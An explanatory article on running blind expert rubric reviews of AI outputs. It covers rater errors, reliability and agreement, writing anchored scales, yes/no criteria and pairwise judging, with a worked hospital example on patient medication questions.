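# Blind expert review of AI outputs with anchored rubrics, and the reliability of the scores

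## What is an expert rubric review, and what can go wrong in one?

An expert rubric review measures the quality of work that has no answer key. Experts in the field score each piece against a written standard, usually without knowing who or what produced it. Examination boards grade essays in much the same way, and most of the vocabulary comes from psychometrics, the study of measurement in psychology and education. AI researchers now use the method to judge what models can do. For example, a claim that a model answers patients' questions as well as a doctor does may depend on ratings from a few specialists using a five-point scale.

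An output is a piece of work that the experts judge, whether a model or a person wrote it. The rubric is the written standard they judge it against. A dimension is a quality they score separately, such as accuracy or clarity.

Suppose hospital staff want to know whether a model could answer patients' questions. They collect two answers to each of ten questions, one from the model and one from a colleague. Three physicians, A, B and C, who wrote none of the answers, score all 20 from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity, which produces a table of 180 scores.

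### From outputs to scores

The staff begin by choosing the outputs. The ten questions should resemble the ones patients send, because a model that does well on easy questions may do badly on harder ones. The staff should also guard against "human" answers that come from a chatbot. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, a comparison on 20 questions, the specialists were told not to consult a language model when writing their answers.

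The rubric defines what each dimension covers, and a good one also describes what an answer needs to earn a 2 or a 4. Some rubrics leave a lot to the experts. In *ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis*, three cardiovascular surgeons scored accuracy using their own clinical judgment and knowledge of current evidence, rather than a single reference guideline.

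The physicians then practise by scoring a few sample answers, comparing their scores and discussing the differences, a step known as calibration. The two orthopaedic surgeons in *Assessing the Quality and Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5 Responses to Patient Questions* held a brief calibration session before they scored 20 answers about hip surgery, mainly to agree on what separates a 4 from a 5.

Before the real scoring starts, the staff remove signs of the source, such as names, typical formatting or a phrase like "as an AI model". This is called blinding, and it may not work. In the thrombosis review, the surgeons saw every answer in the same font and size, and nothing in their booklets identified a model. They received the answers in two batches at least seven days apart, so that their memory of the first batch would fade.

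Each of the hospital's three physicians gets the 20 answers in a different random order and scores them alone. After all three have finished, the staff compare the model's average score with the colleagues' average and calculate how closely the physicians agreed, using a statistic such as weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation coefficient.

Some published reviews skip some of these steps. In *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs*, six spine surgeons scored the answers independently, but they held no calibration session and knew which version of the model had written each answer. According to the paper, their expectations may have raised or lowered the scores.

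### Why the scorers need to be experts

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the term "non-verifiable" for tasks where no exact check, such as checking a proof or running a program's tests, can settle whether the work succeeded. Replying to a patient is one of these tasks. Two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common, and a dangerous one may read well. A person therefore has to judge the replies, and lay readers are a poor choice for this.

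Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected answers from GPT-3, an early language model, to 150 questions from an online health platform. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the answers, 44% of which scored low. Lay participants who did not know the source then judged a selection of the answers. They called the low-accuracy answers valid 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the high-accuracy answers and 81% for answers from doctors. GPT-3 is now obsolete, but the finding may still apply because it concerns how lay readers judge medical answers.

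Lay readers do not always fail so badly. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 lay readers 15 chatbot replies. The researchers had labelled five of the replies inaccurate, but no clinician checked the labels. Between 11% and 36% of participants accepted each inaccurate reply as accurate, with the highest share for a reply about a headache with disturbed vision.

Experts miss errors as well. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an automated grader, a model that scores work in place of an expert, and asked experts on teaching to check it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct output. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of experience read the same 70 chatbot answers about drug treatment. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of them, the advanced evaluator in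 33% and the expert in 56%, so evaluators with more experience did not always find errors in more answers.

How well an expert knows the particular topic matters too. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts reviewed cases where an automated grader had disagreed with them about a research report. Deep experts deferred to the grader less often than near-experts did, and tended to attribute the disagreements to taste.

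### The rating errors

Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, argues that people who score work construct their judgments from their experience, their expectations and their own understanding of the scale, which can lead to systematic errors. Psychometricians had studied these errors for about 75 years when *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) catalogued them.

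Severity is an expert's steady tendency to score lower than others. If B's accuracy scores average 3.1 while A's average 3.9 and C's 3.8 on the same 20 answers, B is severe. Eckes notes that researchers generally consider severity the most pervasive and harmful of the errors. A correlation does not reveal it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1000. All 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores (between .47 and .56), yet the most severe and the most lenient were 219 points apart. A correlation would also miss such a difference between human experts.

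In the hospital's review, B's severity does limited damage because B scores every answer, which lowers both the model's average and the colleagues'. If the staff had saved time by giving the model's answers to B and the colleagues' answers to A, B's severity alone would have put the model's average 0.8 points behind.

The halo effect occurs when a reviewer's overall impression sets the scores on every dimension. C reads a warm, well-organised answer and gives it three 5s, although it leaves out the symptoms that should send the patient to an emergency room. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) made a similar mistake. They took dense text and many references, credible or not, as signs of quality, and they missed factual errors.

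Halo is hard to prove from the scores alone, since accurate answers may actually be clearer and more complete. Scoring each dimension separately can reduce it. When Sunkavalli had models score each dimension in a separate call, halo fell by half, and Rao and Callison-Burch built the same separation into their grading software. Physicians could score all 20 answers for accuracy before starting on completeness, but they would have to read every answer three times.

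Scores can also crowd together. A might give 17 of the 20 answers a 4 for clarity, or C might give nearly everything a 5. Crowding at the middle of the scale is called central tendency. Crowding at the top leaves no room to separate a good answer from an excellent one. Two experts who both crowd their scores around the same score will agree nearly all the time, but their scores will hardly distinguish the answers.

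Drift is a change in an expert's standard over time. Suppose expert B scores ten answers on Monday and ten on Friday, and by Friday gives a 4 to an answer that would have earned a 3 on Monday. Practice and fatigue are two likely causes. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested a statistical method for finding such patterns. The method was more likely than not to detect practice or fatigue effects only when they were very large. A review of 20 answers is unlikely to reveal drift after the fact.

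Order effects occur when the outputs an expert has just read influence the next score. After a superb answer, an ordinary one may score lower than it otherwise would, which psychologists call contrast, or higher, which they call assimilation. Early experiments with untrained essay graders mostly found contrast. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) found assimilation in the scores that 88 qualified raters gave to 67,500 English essays from a Chinese university entrance examination, using a 20-point scale.

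Among students with the same results on the rest of the test, a rater's next score averaged 1.8 points higher after nine high scores in a row than after nine scores with no high ones. Such runs were rare. In a more typical comparison, the next score was 0.6 points higher, or 13% of a standard deviation, when four of the last nine scores were high than when only one was. The effect was smaller among more experienced raters. Giving each physician the answers in a different random order does not remove the effect, but it keeps an answer from always being scored right after the same other answer.

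### What a score consists of

A simple model divides every score into three parts:

score = quality of the output − severity of the expert + remainder

The accuracy scores average 3.6 across all three physicians and 3.1 for B, so B has a severity of 0.5. Answer 7 gets a 4 from A, a 3 from B and a 5 from C. Its average of 4.0 is the best available estimate of its quality. Based on quality and severity alone, B should have given it 3.5, half a point more than B did. This half-point remainder combines all other influences on the score, such as B's particular dislike of this answer, the answer before it, fatigue or a slip of attention. With only one score from each physician for each answer, nobody can tell these influences apart.

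Psychometricians often use a more refined version, the many-facet Rasch model, which *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* sets out. It replaces the raw score with the log-odds of receiving a given score and not the one below:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − βₖ − η

Here θ is the output's quality, βₖ is the difficulty of reaching score k on that dimension, and η is the expert's severity. In this basic form, each expert's severity is fixed. According to the paper, that is too strict because real raters fluctuate, and it describes extensions that let severity vary.

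The size of each part depends on the review. In the Chinese examination, differences between essays accounted for 51.9% of the variance in scores (the usual measure of spread), and differences in severity between raters for only 1.6%. The remainder, 46.5%, came from neither the essay's general standard nor any rater's steady severity, even though the raters were qualified and their work was closely managed.

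### Agreement, reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between outputs:

reliability = output variance / (output variance + severity variance + remainder variance)

By this definition, a single score in the Chinese examination had a reliability of about 0.52. A value of 1 would mean that all variation in the scores reflected the essays, and a value of 0 that none did. *We need to talk about reliability* explains that at 0.5, true differences and error contribute equally to the variation. Some formulas leave severity out of the denominator when only the ranking of the outputs matters.

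Agreement is the degree to which experts give the same output identical scores. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* that researchers often use "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably, although the words name different properties.

The formula shows how agreement and reliability can differ. Suppose the hospital's accuracy scores have an output variance of 0.6, a severity variance of 0.1 and a remainder variance of 0.3. Reliability is then 0.6 / 1.0, or 0.6. Now suppose the staff had picked 20 answers of nearly equal quality, with an output variance of only 0.1. The physicians differ from one another exactly as much as before, but reliability drops to 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. A reliability figure therefore depends on the particular set of outputs as much as on the experts. Experts can also disagree on every score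 and still put the answers in the same order, as when B always scores exactly one point below A.

Validity is whether the scores measure the quality they are meant to measure, and neither agreement nor reliability guarantees it. For example, an answer might give a drug dose that was standard for years until a safety warning lowered it last spring. None of the three physicians has seen the warning, so all three give the answer a 5 for accuracy. They agree perfectly on an answer that could hurt someone. If they share many such gaps in their knowledge, the whole table of scores can be reliable and still rank the answers wrongly.

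This also happens in real reviews. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes an older study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed significantly about the staff, although their ratings were lenient and showed a halo effect. Expert reviewers also approved the questions and answer keys of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, put the error rate at 18% after its own check. Both figures are high for questions and answers that experts had approved, though the reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not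 have to verify it fully.

Collecting more scores does not correct an error that all the experts share. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores from the same model made the result steadier but no closer to the human standard, and averaging the scores of physicians who share a blind spot would not remove their error either. To detect a shared error, the staff need to compare the panel's scores with something outside the panel. Eckes notes that in educational testing this is most often a set of benchmark scores that another group of experts has agreed on.

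## How are the dimensions and anchors of a rubric written?

The hospital staff have chosen their three dimensions and a five-point scale, but they still have to decide which qualities belong to each dimension and what an answer must do to earn a 3. If two physicians understand "accurate" differently, they will disagree even if both read the answers carefully.

### Choosing the dimensions

The dimensions should suit the decision that the scores will inform. The staff want to know whether patients could rely on the model's answers, so the rubric should score accuracy but not originality. Each dimension also has to apply to the outputs. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can build working simulations of engineering systems. Its software scores six dimensions, but experts decide which ones apply to each task. Accuracy applies to all 101 tasks, while control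 (roughly, whether the system responds to its inputs as it should) applies to only 35.

The staff can check that two dimensions are distinct by describing an output that would score high on one and low on the other. This is easy for accuracy and clarity, since an answer can be clear and wrong. Accuracy and completeness are harder to separate. Suppose an answer leaves out the symptoms that should send the patient to an emergency room. Physician A takes a point off completeness only, while Physician B also takes a point off accuracy because the omission gives the patient a false idea of the risk. Physician B has then penalised one fault twice. The staff can prevent this with a rule that accuracy covers what the answer states and completeness covers what it leaves out. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes a similar rule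 in German law exams, where examiners may not penalise an error again in later steps that are wrong only because of it.

Factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, can help with the check. *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) used it to separate the components of engineers' job performance. If the accuracy and completeness scores almost always moved together, the staff might merge the two dimensions. But a strong halo effect would produce the same pattern, so they should reread the definitions before merging them.

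Separate scores show where an output fails. One overall score is quicker to collect, and it makes more sense when the review serves a single decision or when the qualities only matter in combination. Zhang and colleagues asked their experts for one overall score to find out whether the software's total matched an expert's judgment of the whole simulation.

The staff can also score several dimensions and average them. In a US Army report, *The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales*, superiors rated 53 civilian supervisors on 13 scales, and the analysis suggested that the average of the 13 would be highly reliable. However, an average can hide a serious fault. An answer that scores 5 for completeness, 5 for clarity and 1 for accuracy could hurt somebody, but it averages 3.7, the same as an answer that scores 4, 4 and 3.

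Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying the dimension scores instead of adding them, which gives a geometric mean. With three equally weighted dimensions, the formula is:

overall score = (accuracy × completeness × clarity)^(1/3)

The dangerous answer now gets 2.9 and the other gets 3.6. In SimuVerity the dimension scores run from 0 to 100, so a zero on any dimension that applies makes the overall score zero. The hospital could instead reject any answer that scores below 3 for accuracy, which is easier to explain.

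### Smith and Kendall's procedure

In 1963, the psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall published the best-known procedure for writing anchors, which was meant for rating people's performance at work. It produces behaviourally anchored rating scales, whose anchors describe what people did instead of using adjectives such as "good" or "poor". For model outputs, the equivalent anchor describes what an answer contained.

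The staff begin by asking a group of physicians for incidents, meaning specific examples of answers that served a patient well or badly, and they collect 60. One answer told a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, that daily ibuprofen was safe. Another, about chest pain, didn't mention calling an ambulance. A third used the word "contraindicated" without explaining it. The staff then assign each incident to a dimension.

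In the next step, called retranslation, a second, comparable group of ten physicians sorts the incidents again without seeing the first assignment. They receive the incidents in random order, along with the definitions of the dimensions. The staff have decided beforehand to keep an incident only if at least eight of the ten put it in its original dimension. All ten put the ibuprofen incident under accuracy, so the staff keep it. Six put the chest pain incident under completeness and four under accuracy, so the staff either drop it or improve the definitions and repeat the sorting. A dimension that loses most of its incidents probably overlaps with another and should be dropped too.

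Each physician then rates every surviving incident from very ineffective to very effective, on a scale that usually has between five and nine points. An incident's average rating sets its position on the scale, but it can serve as an anchor only if the ratings are close together. Nine physicians give the ibuprofen incident a 1 and one gives it a 2, which makes it a good anchor for the bottom of the scale. Another incident, in which the answer gave the right dose for the wrong reason, gets a 2 from five physicians and a 4 from the other five. Its average of 3 would put it in the middle of the scale, but no physician rated it a 3, so the staff drop it.

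The procedure is valuable mostly because of the second group. The people who write a rubric know what they meant by each dimension, and retranslation shows whether anyone else can tell. The procedure also takes a lot of work. *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, a report on job interviews, associates these scales with better reliability and validity and less bias, but calls them time-consuming and expensive to build. Its researchers tried to save effort by collecting answers to 12 interview questions online and writing anchors from them. A hospital could do something similar at little cost by having several models, including weak ones, answer the same question, though physicians would still have to sort and rate the answers.

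### One accuracy scale in three forms

Suppose a patient asks, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin, so doctors usually recommend paracetamol (acetaminophen) instead. The table shows three ways to write the hospital's accuracy scale. In the first, the middle points have no labels.

| Score | Numbers with labelled ends | A sentence at every point | A sample answer at every point |
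|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very accurate | No factual errors | "Avoid ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely with warfarin. Paracetamol is usually safer. If you need it for more than a few days, tell your warfarin clinic." |
| 4 | | An error that would not change what the patient does | "Avoid ibuprofen, which stops warfarin from working. Paracetamol is usually safer. If you need it for more than a few days, tell your warfarin clinic." |
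| 3 | | An error that could change what the patient does, with little risk of harm | "Avoid ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely with warfarin. No other painkiller is safe either, so wait for the headache to pass." |
| 2 | | An error that puts the patient at some risk of serious harm | "One ibuprofen tablet is safe with warfarin as long as you take it with food. Paracetamol is another option." |
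| 1 | Very inaccurate | An error that puts the patient at high risk of serious harm | "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. You can take it every day for as long as the headaches last." |

When only the ends of the scale are labelled, the physicians know little more than which direction is better. Suppose an answer gives the right advice for the wrong reason, like the sample at 4. A gives it a 4 because the patient will do the right thing, B gives it a 2 because a medical answer should not get the mechanism wrong, and both have used the scale correctly. *Rating Scales and Shared Meaning* warns that without clear, shared definitions, people use the points of a scale in their own ways. According to *Rating Scales Numeric Values May Change the Meaning of Scale Labels* (1991), the choice of numbers may even change what the labels mean to them.

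The sentences settle the dispute between A and B. The answer gets a 4 because the wrong reason would not change what the patient does. B has to accept that consequences count for more than mechanisms. B may think this is the wrong standard, but all three physicians now use it.

Reviewers can still disagree about how an anchor's wording applies. For example, one answer allows "the occasional ibuprofen" with warfarin. Reviewer C considers the risk modest and gives it a 2, while Reviewer B has seen patients bleed and gives it a 1. The sample answers help because the new answer is much closer to the sample scored 2 than to the sample scored 1, which recommends daily use.

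Each sample answer fits only one question, so the hospital's ten questions would need 50 of them. Samples also help little with a fault that none of them contains, such as an invented reference. An expert may match an answer to a sample by its length or tone, so the samples should differ in accuracy and as little else as possible. A sensible compromise is to describe every point on the scale in a sentence and add a few samples where the physicians disagree most, often between two neighbouring scores.

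The anchors' wording may matter too. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, found that anchors in everyday language produced the expected score 29 percentage points more often than anchors in formal survey jargon. In that experiment, software compared each text with the anchors, so the result may not carry over to experts. Plain sentences are still a reasonable choice for the hospital, since experts can check an answer against them more easily.

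*SimuVerity* describes every point on its five-point scale. Two engineering experts independently judged 30 simulations that Claude Opus 4.8 had built. They gave a 1 if a simulation clearly failed its requirements, a 2 if it failed most of them, a 3 if the case was borderline or the evidence insufficient, a 4 if it largely met the requirements, and a 5 if it clearly met them with a complete implementation. The experts gave identical scores to 21 simulations, differed by one point on seven and by two points on two. Weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and penalises larger differences more heavily, was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

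The descriptions may have contributed to this result, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the same experts without them. The choice of simulations also favoured a high kappa. Like reliability, kappa tends to be higher when the outputs differ widely in quality, and the researchers deliberately picked cases from the whole range, including eight high scorers and 12 that the software had scored zero in total.

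Another weakness is that a 3, the middle point, can mean either that a simulation is mediocre or that the expert could not tell. The two are counted the same when scores are averaged. A separate "cannot judge" option would distinguish them.

### Lists of yes/no criteria

Many recent tests of AI models replace the graded scale with a list of specific criteria, each worth a number of points. HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, is one example. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, adds up the points for each criterion and divides by the maximum:

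score = points earned / points possible

In PLawBench, a model assigns the scores, but a physician can use the same formula. A list for the warfarin question might have four criteria. Answer X says that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding but that a tablet or two will be fine, suggests paracetamol instead, and explains when a headache needs urgent care. Answer Y says only, "No, avoid ibuprofen, because it makes bleeding more likely with warfarin."

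| Criterion | Points possible | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mentions the risk of bleeding | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suggests paracetamol | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Says when a headache needs urgent care | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Both answers score 0.6, although X is thorough but unsafe and Y is safe but thin. On the accuracy scale anchored with sentences, X would get a 2 and Y a 5.

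A similar problem arose in a Polish study that Nagl describes. A model graded three model-written legal judgments, using an official examination committee's criteria and correct legal analysis, and gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends deciding before grading starts which errors should carry an extra deduction or cap the grade, though nobody has tested whether such a rule would have caught the errors in the Polish case. The hospital's rule could cap the score at 0.3 for any answer that recommends a dangerous drug combination.

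When a criterion does not apply, it is unclear whether its points should count toward the total by which the score is divided. Nagl gives the example of an exam with two questions, A worth four points and B worth six, in which B arises only if the student answers A in a certain way. One student defends the opposite answer to A well, earns all four points and never reaches B. Dividing by ten gives 0.4 and penalizes a legitimate solution, while dividing by four gives a perfect score for much less work than other students did. No formula can determine what is fair, so the examiner has to make a rule, and whoever grades the exam should record "not applicable" separately from "not met".

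Yes/no criteria tend to produce more agreement than finer scales. Nagl cites a study in which experts agreed almost perfectly on them, although in another study, on legal research, the kappa between lawyers was only 0.64. Agreement rises partly because yes/no criteria discard information. If one grader gives an answer a 4 and another gives it a 5, they disagree on the scale, but both would answer yes to "Is it accurate enough to send?" Writing the criteria takes time, because they have to anticipate what a good answer contains. Each PLawBench task, including its criteria, took about three hours of expert work. An excellent point that nobody foresaw gets no credit unless the rubric reserves some marks for it. Nagl would allow up to a tenth of the total for this, if the grader gives a written reason.

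The hospital could combine the two formats, using yes/no criteria for the facts that every answer to a question must contain and a graded scale for clarity, which is hard to break down into separate facts.

### Scoring an output or choosing between two

Experts can also compare two outputs and pick the better one, which requires no scale. GDPval, a test of AI models on professional tasks, uses this method. The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one alone.

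Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, compared scoring answers against a list of criteria worth points with choosing between answers in pairs. They prompted a model to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Each of 51 lawyers scored the answers for some tasks and compared them in pairs for others. The rankings from the pairs had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match, while those from the criteria averaged 0.15. Choosing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7 for scoring.

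The gap looks smaller on closer inspection. In individual judgments, the lawyers favoured the answer of higher intended quality 67% of the time when they chose and 54% when they scored, where chance would give 50%. The better answer was also nearly always longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones and showed 300 of the new pairs to lawyers who had judged the originals. These lawyers chose the excellent answer 44% of the time, down from 70%. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length, though some of the extra length may have been useful content.

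The criteria may also have been poorly suited to the task. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on each criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. A criterion that excellent and mediocre answers meet equally often cannot be used to distinguish them, so a better list of criteria might have given better results.

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons in law teaching. Sixteen US professors of contract law wrote questions that students might ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by other people. Two Google AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 at a similar length. The professors then made 2,918 blind choices between two answers, some of them between the two AI systems. Each time, they had to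 pick the answer they would rather give a student, without the option of a tie. The researchers mentioned clarity, accuracy and usefulness for teaching in the instructions, but told the professors to go with their "holistic judgment".

The 16 professors preferred the AI answer to a professor's answer about 75% of the time. Each of them chose the AI answer more often than not, and the lowest individual rate was 56%. They also agreed with one another more than their shared preference for AI answers would explain, most of all on policy questions, where two professors made the same choice about 77% of the time. This suggests that they shared a standard even without a rubric. One reason not to use a rubric is that legal questions often have no single correct answer. "Two opposing arguments can both be good," Sarath Sanga, one of the professors, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law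 Professors in Stanford Law Study*.

But a win rate ranks outputs without showing whether any of them is good enough. If both answers to the warfarin question recommended daily ibuprofen, one would still win. A win rate also depends on the competing answers. The professors were told to spend no more than about three minutes on an answer and to avoid research, and the AI might have won less often against answers that took them an hour. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot rule out that professors found the AI answers merely "good enough".

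The professors could also flag any answer as harmful to a student's learning, whichever answer they preferred. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of their colleagues' answers, with rates for individual colleagues between 1% and 40%. Unlike the win rate, the flags are based on judging each answer on its own, but they set only a minimum standard, since an unflagged answer could be excellent or barely acceptable.

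The hospital wants to know whether patients can rely on the answers, so the physicians need a standard that does not depend on the other model's answers. If the hospital only wanted to pick the better of two models, comparing answers in pairs would probably be quicker. The physicians could also do both, first scoring each answer for accuracy and then choosing between the two answers to each question. Pairwise comparisons can use a rubric too. Nagl reports that when GPT-5 graded four US law exams with the professor's rubric, comparing answers in pairs worked no better than scoring them one at a time.

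## What do anchors do to the spread of scores?

If nearly every answer gets a 4 for accuracy, the hospital's staff cannot tell which answers to trust. People who design reviews often add anchors to spread the scores out. Anchors can do that, but they can also pull the scores together, and the spread alone does not show whether the scores have improved.

### Why scores crowd together

On a scale with labels only at its ends, each physician uses their own rule to turn an impression such as "fine, apart from one slip" into a number. Physician A may also compare the output with what a busy colleague would write, while B compares it with a textbook and C with what patients find online. *The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, a set of guidelines for assessing medical trainees, criticises scales that run from "poor" to "excellent" partly because they leave it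 unclear whether to compare a trainee with other trainees or with some other standard.

When raters each use their own rules, scores often cluster at one or two points near the top of the scale. Most answers from a current model read well, and a physician may hesitate to give a 2 without a definition to justify it. Some people also seem to avoid the ends of a scale while others do not, according to earlier research cited in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020).

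Suppose six of the hospital's 20 answers have no factual errors and six have an error that would not change what the patient does. Four have an error that could change it with little risk, three put the patient at some risk of serious harm, and one puts the patient at high risk. Without anchors, A gives the six error-free answers a 5, the next ten a 4 because they are "basically right", and the last four a 3 because they "have problems". The average is 4.1, and the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is 0.7.

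When a sentence describes every point on the scale, A has to separate harmless errors from those that could mislead a patient, and the risky answers from the one very risky answer. A's scores for the same 20 answers now range from 1 to 5. The average falls to 3.65 and the standard deviation rises to 1.2. A may have noticed the same faults both times, but can now use the low and middle points because they are defined.

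*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) uses the term "restriction of range" for crowding anywhere on the scale, not only in the middle. A's first set of scores has a restricted range but no central tendency, since the average is well above the midpoint of 3. Some researchers have tested for crowding by checking how close the average is to the midpoint, which would have missed the crowding in A's scores.

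Anchors narrow the spread of scores when the highest and lowest are too extreme. If a 5 means "no physician could improve this answer" and a 1 means "every statement is false", probably none of the 20 answers will get either score, which leaves only three of the five points in use. The staff can check for this before the review by scoring a dozen varied answers and looking for points that nobody uses. The dozen should include some bad answers, because if every answer is safe, an unused 1 doesn't show a fault in the scale.

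A narrower spread can also be an improvement. When the staff look at all three physicians' scores together, part of the spread exists only because B is severe. In the earlier example, the accuracy scores had an output variance of 0.6, a severity variance of 0.1 and a remainder of 0.3, which gave a reliability of 0.6. If anchors removed the differences in severity and cut the remainder to 0.2, the total variance would fall from 1.0 to 0.8, but reliability would rise to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

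### When a wider spread helps

The simplest way to widen the spread is to renumber the scale. If the staff replace 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, every distance between two scores doubles. Nobody has learned anything new about the answers, and the reliability formula confirms it. Suppose the output variance is 1 and the error variance, which combines severity and the remainder, is 0.49:

reliability = 1 / (1 + 0.49) = 0.67

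Variance is measured in squared units, so doubling every distance multiplies both parts by four:

reliability = 4 / (4 + 1.96) = 0.67

Reliability improves only when the output variance grows relative to the error variance. The table compares this renumbering with three other changes.

| Change | Output variance | Error variance | Standard deviation of scores | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
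| None | 1 | 0.49 | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| Every distance doubles | 4 | 1.96 | 2.44 | 0.67 |
| The outputs separate more | 2 | 0.49 | 1.58 | 0.80 |
| The experts disagree more | 1 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| The experts disagree less | 1 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.80 |

Greater separation and greater disagreement both raise the standard deviation to 1.58, but reliability is twice as high with greater separation. The staff cannot tell from a single expert's scores which has happened, so they need at least two scores for each answer. They should also compare the scales on the same answers, because a more varied set of answers would raise the output variance on any scale.

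### Models that scored with and without a rubric

The largest recent comparison, *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026), used models as raters. Four open models recommended treatment for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, then scored the recommendations on seven questions, such as whether the dose was right and whether the advice covered side effects.

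Each model scored every recommendation in two ways. In the first, it gave a number from 0 to 100, guided only by general descriptions of what different score ranges mean. In the second, it received a rubric listing what a good recommendation for that patient should contain. It gave each item 0 points if the recommendation missed it, 1 if the recommendation covered it partly and 2 if the recommendation covered it fully. Software added up the points and converted the total to a score out of 100.

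Without the patient's rubric, the average score for each of the seven questions was between 74 and 78. With it, the averages fell by between 7.69 and 49.64 points. The interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) became 1.68 to 3.67 times as large. The share of scores at 80 or above fell from 41–52% to 11–34%.

The rubric did more than stretch the scale, because it widened the gap between better and worse recommendations more than it increased error. Baek and colleagues had produced two grades of recommendation, one written from the patient's case alone and a better one written with reference documents as well. The rubric multiplied the average gap between the two grades by 1.76 to 5.10, depending on the question. When the same model scored the same recommendation again, the standard deviation of its scores was 9.08 points with the rubric and 5.79 without it, or about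 1.6 times as large. The most lenient and most severe of the four models were about 13 points apart with or without the rubric.

However, the experiment's design partly caused the larger gap. The researchers had aligned the reference documents with the rubric, so the better recommendations came from models given material on the same criteria the raters later checked. On side effects, the better recommendations averaged 84 with or without the rubric, while the others averaged 69 without it and 12 with it. The spread on this question became so wide mainly because the scores split into two groups.

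The rubric also supplied facts that the raters may have lacked. The average score fell most, from 77 to 27, on the question of whether the treatment met South Korea's health insurance reimbursement rules. A model without this information can easily approve a treatment that breaks the rules. A Korean diabetes specialist would already know many of them, so the same rubric would probably lower the specialist's scores less.

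The study does not isolate the effect of anchors, because even the raters without a rubric had descriptions of the score ranges, and those with one also had new medical content and a different way of producing the score. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the content from that of the format. They also did not compare either set of scores with clinicians' scores.

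Using the rubric also changed the order of the raters by severity and of the models by score. Gemma-4 was the most lenient of the four raters without the rubric and the most severe with it, so a correction for severity calculated on one scale may fail on another. On all seven questions, Gemma-4's own recommendations scored higher than Qwen-3.5's without the rubric and lower with it. If the hospital were choosing between two models, its decision could depend on the scale.

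*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) comes closer to testing definitions alone. Models scored political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10, for example from anti-Western to pro-Western. Two of the models, Gemini and Grok, first scored the parties with only the names of each scale's two ends, and later scored the same parties with written definitions of each scale.

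The definitions changed scores by an average of 1.79 points, and 19% of scores changed by three points or more. For example, one model first gave the Israeli party Likud +4 for commitment to liberal democracy, apparently because the party takes part in elections. When given a definition of the scale that also covered how a party uses power, the model gave Likud −3. The average gap between the two models' scores narrowed from 2.81 to 2.50 points, and their correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.89. In a looser comparison of eight models, the average gap fell from 2.43 to 2.12 points.

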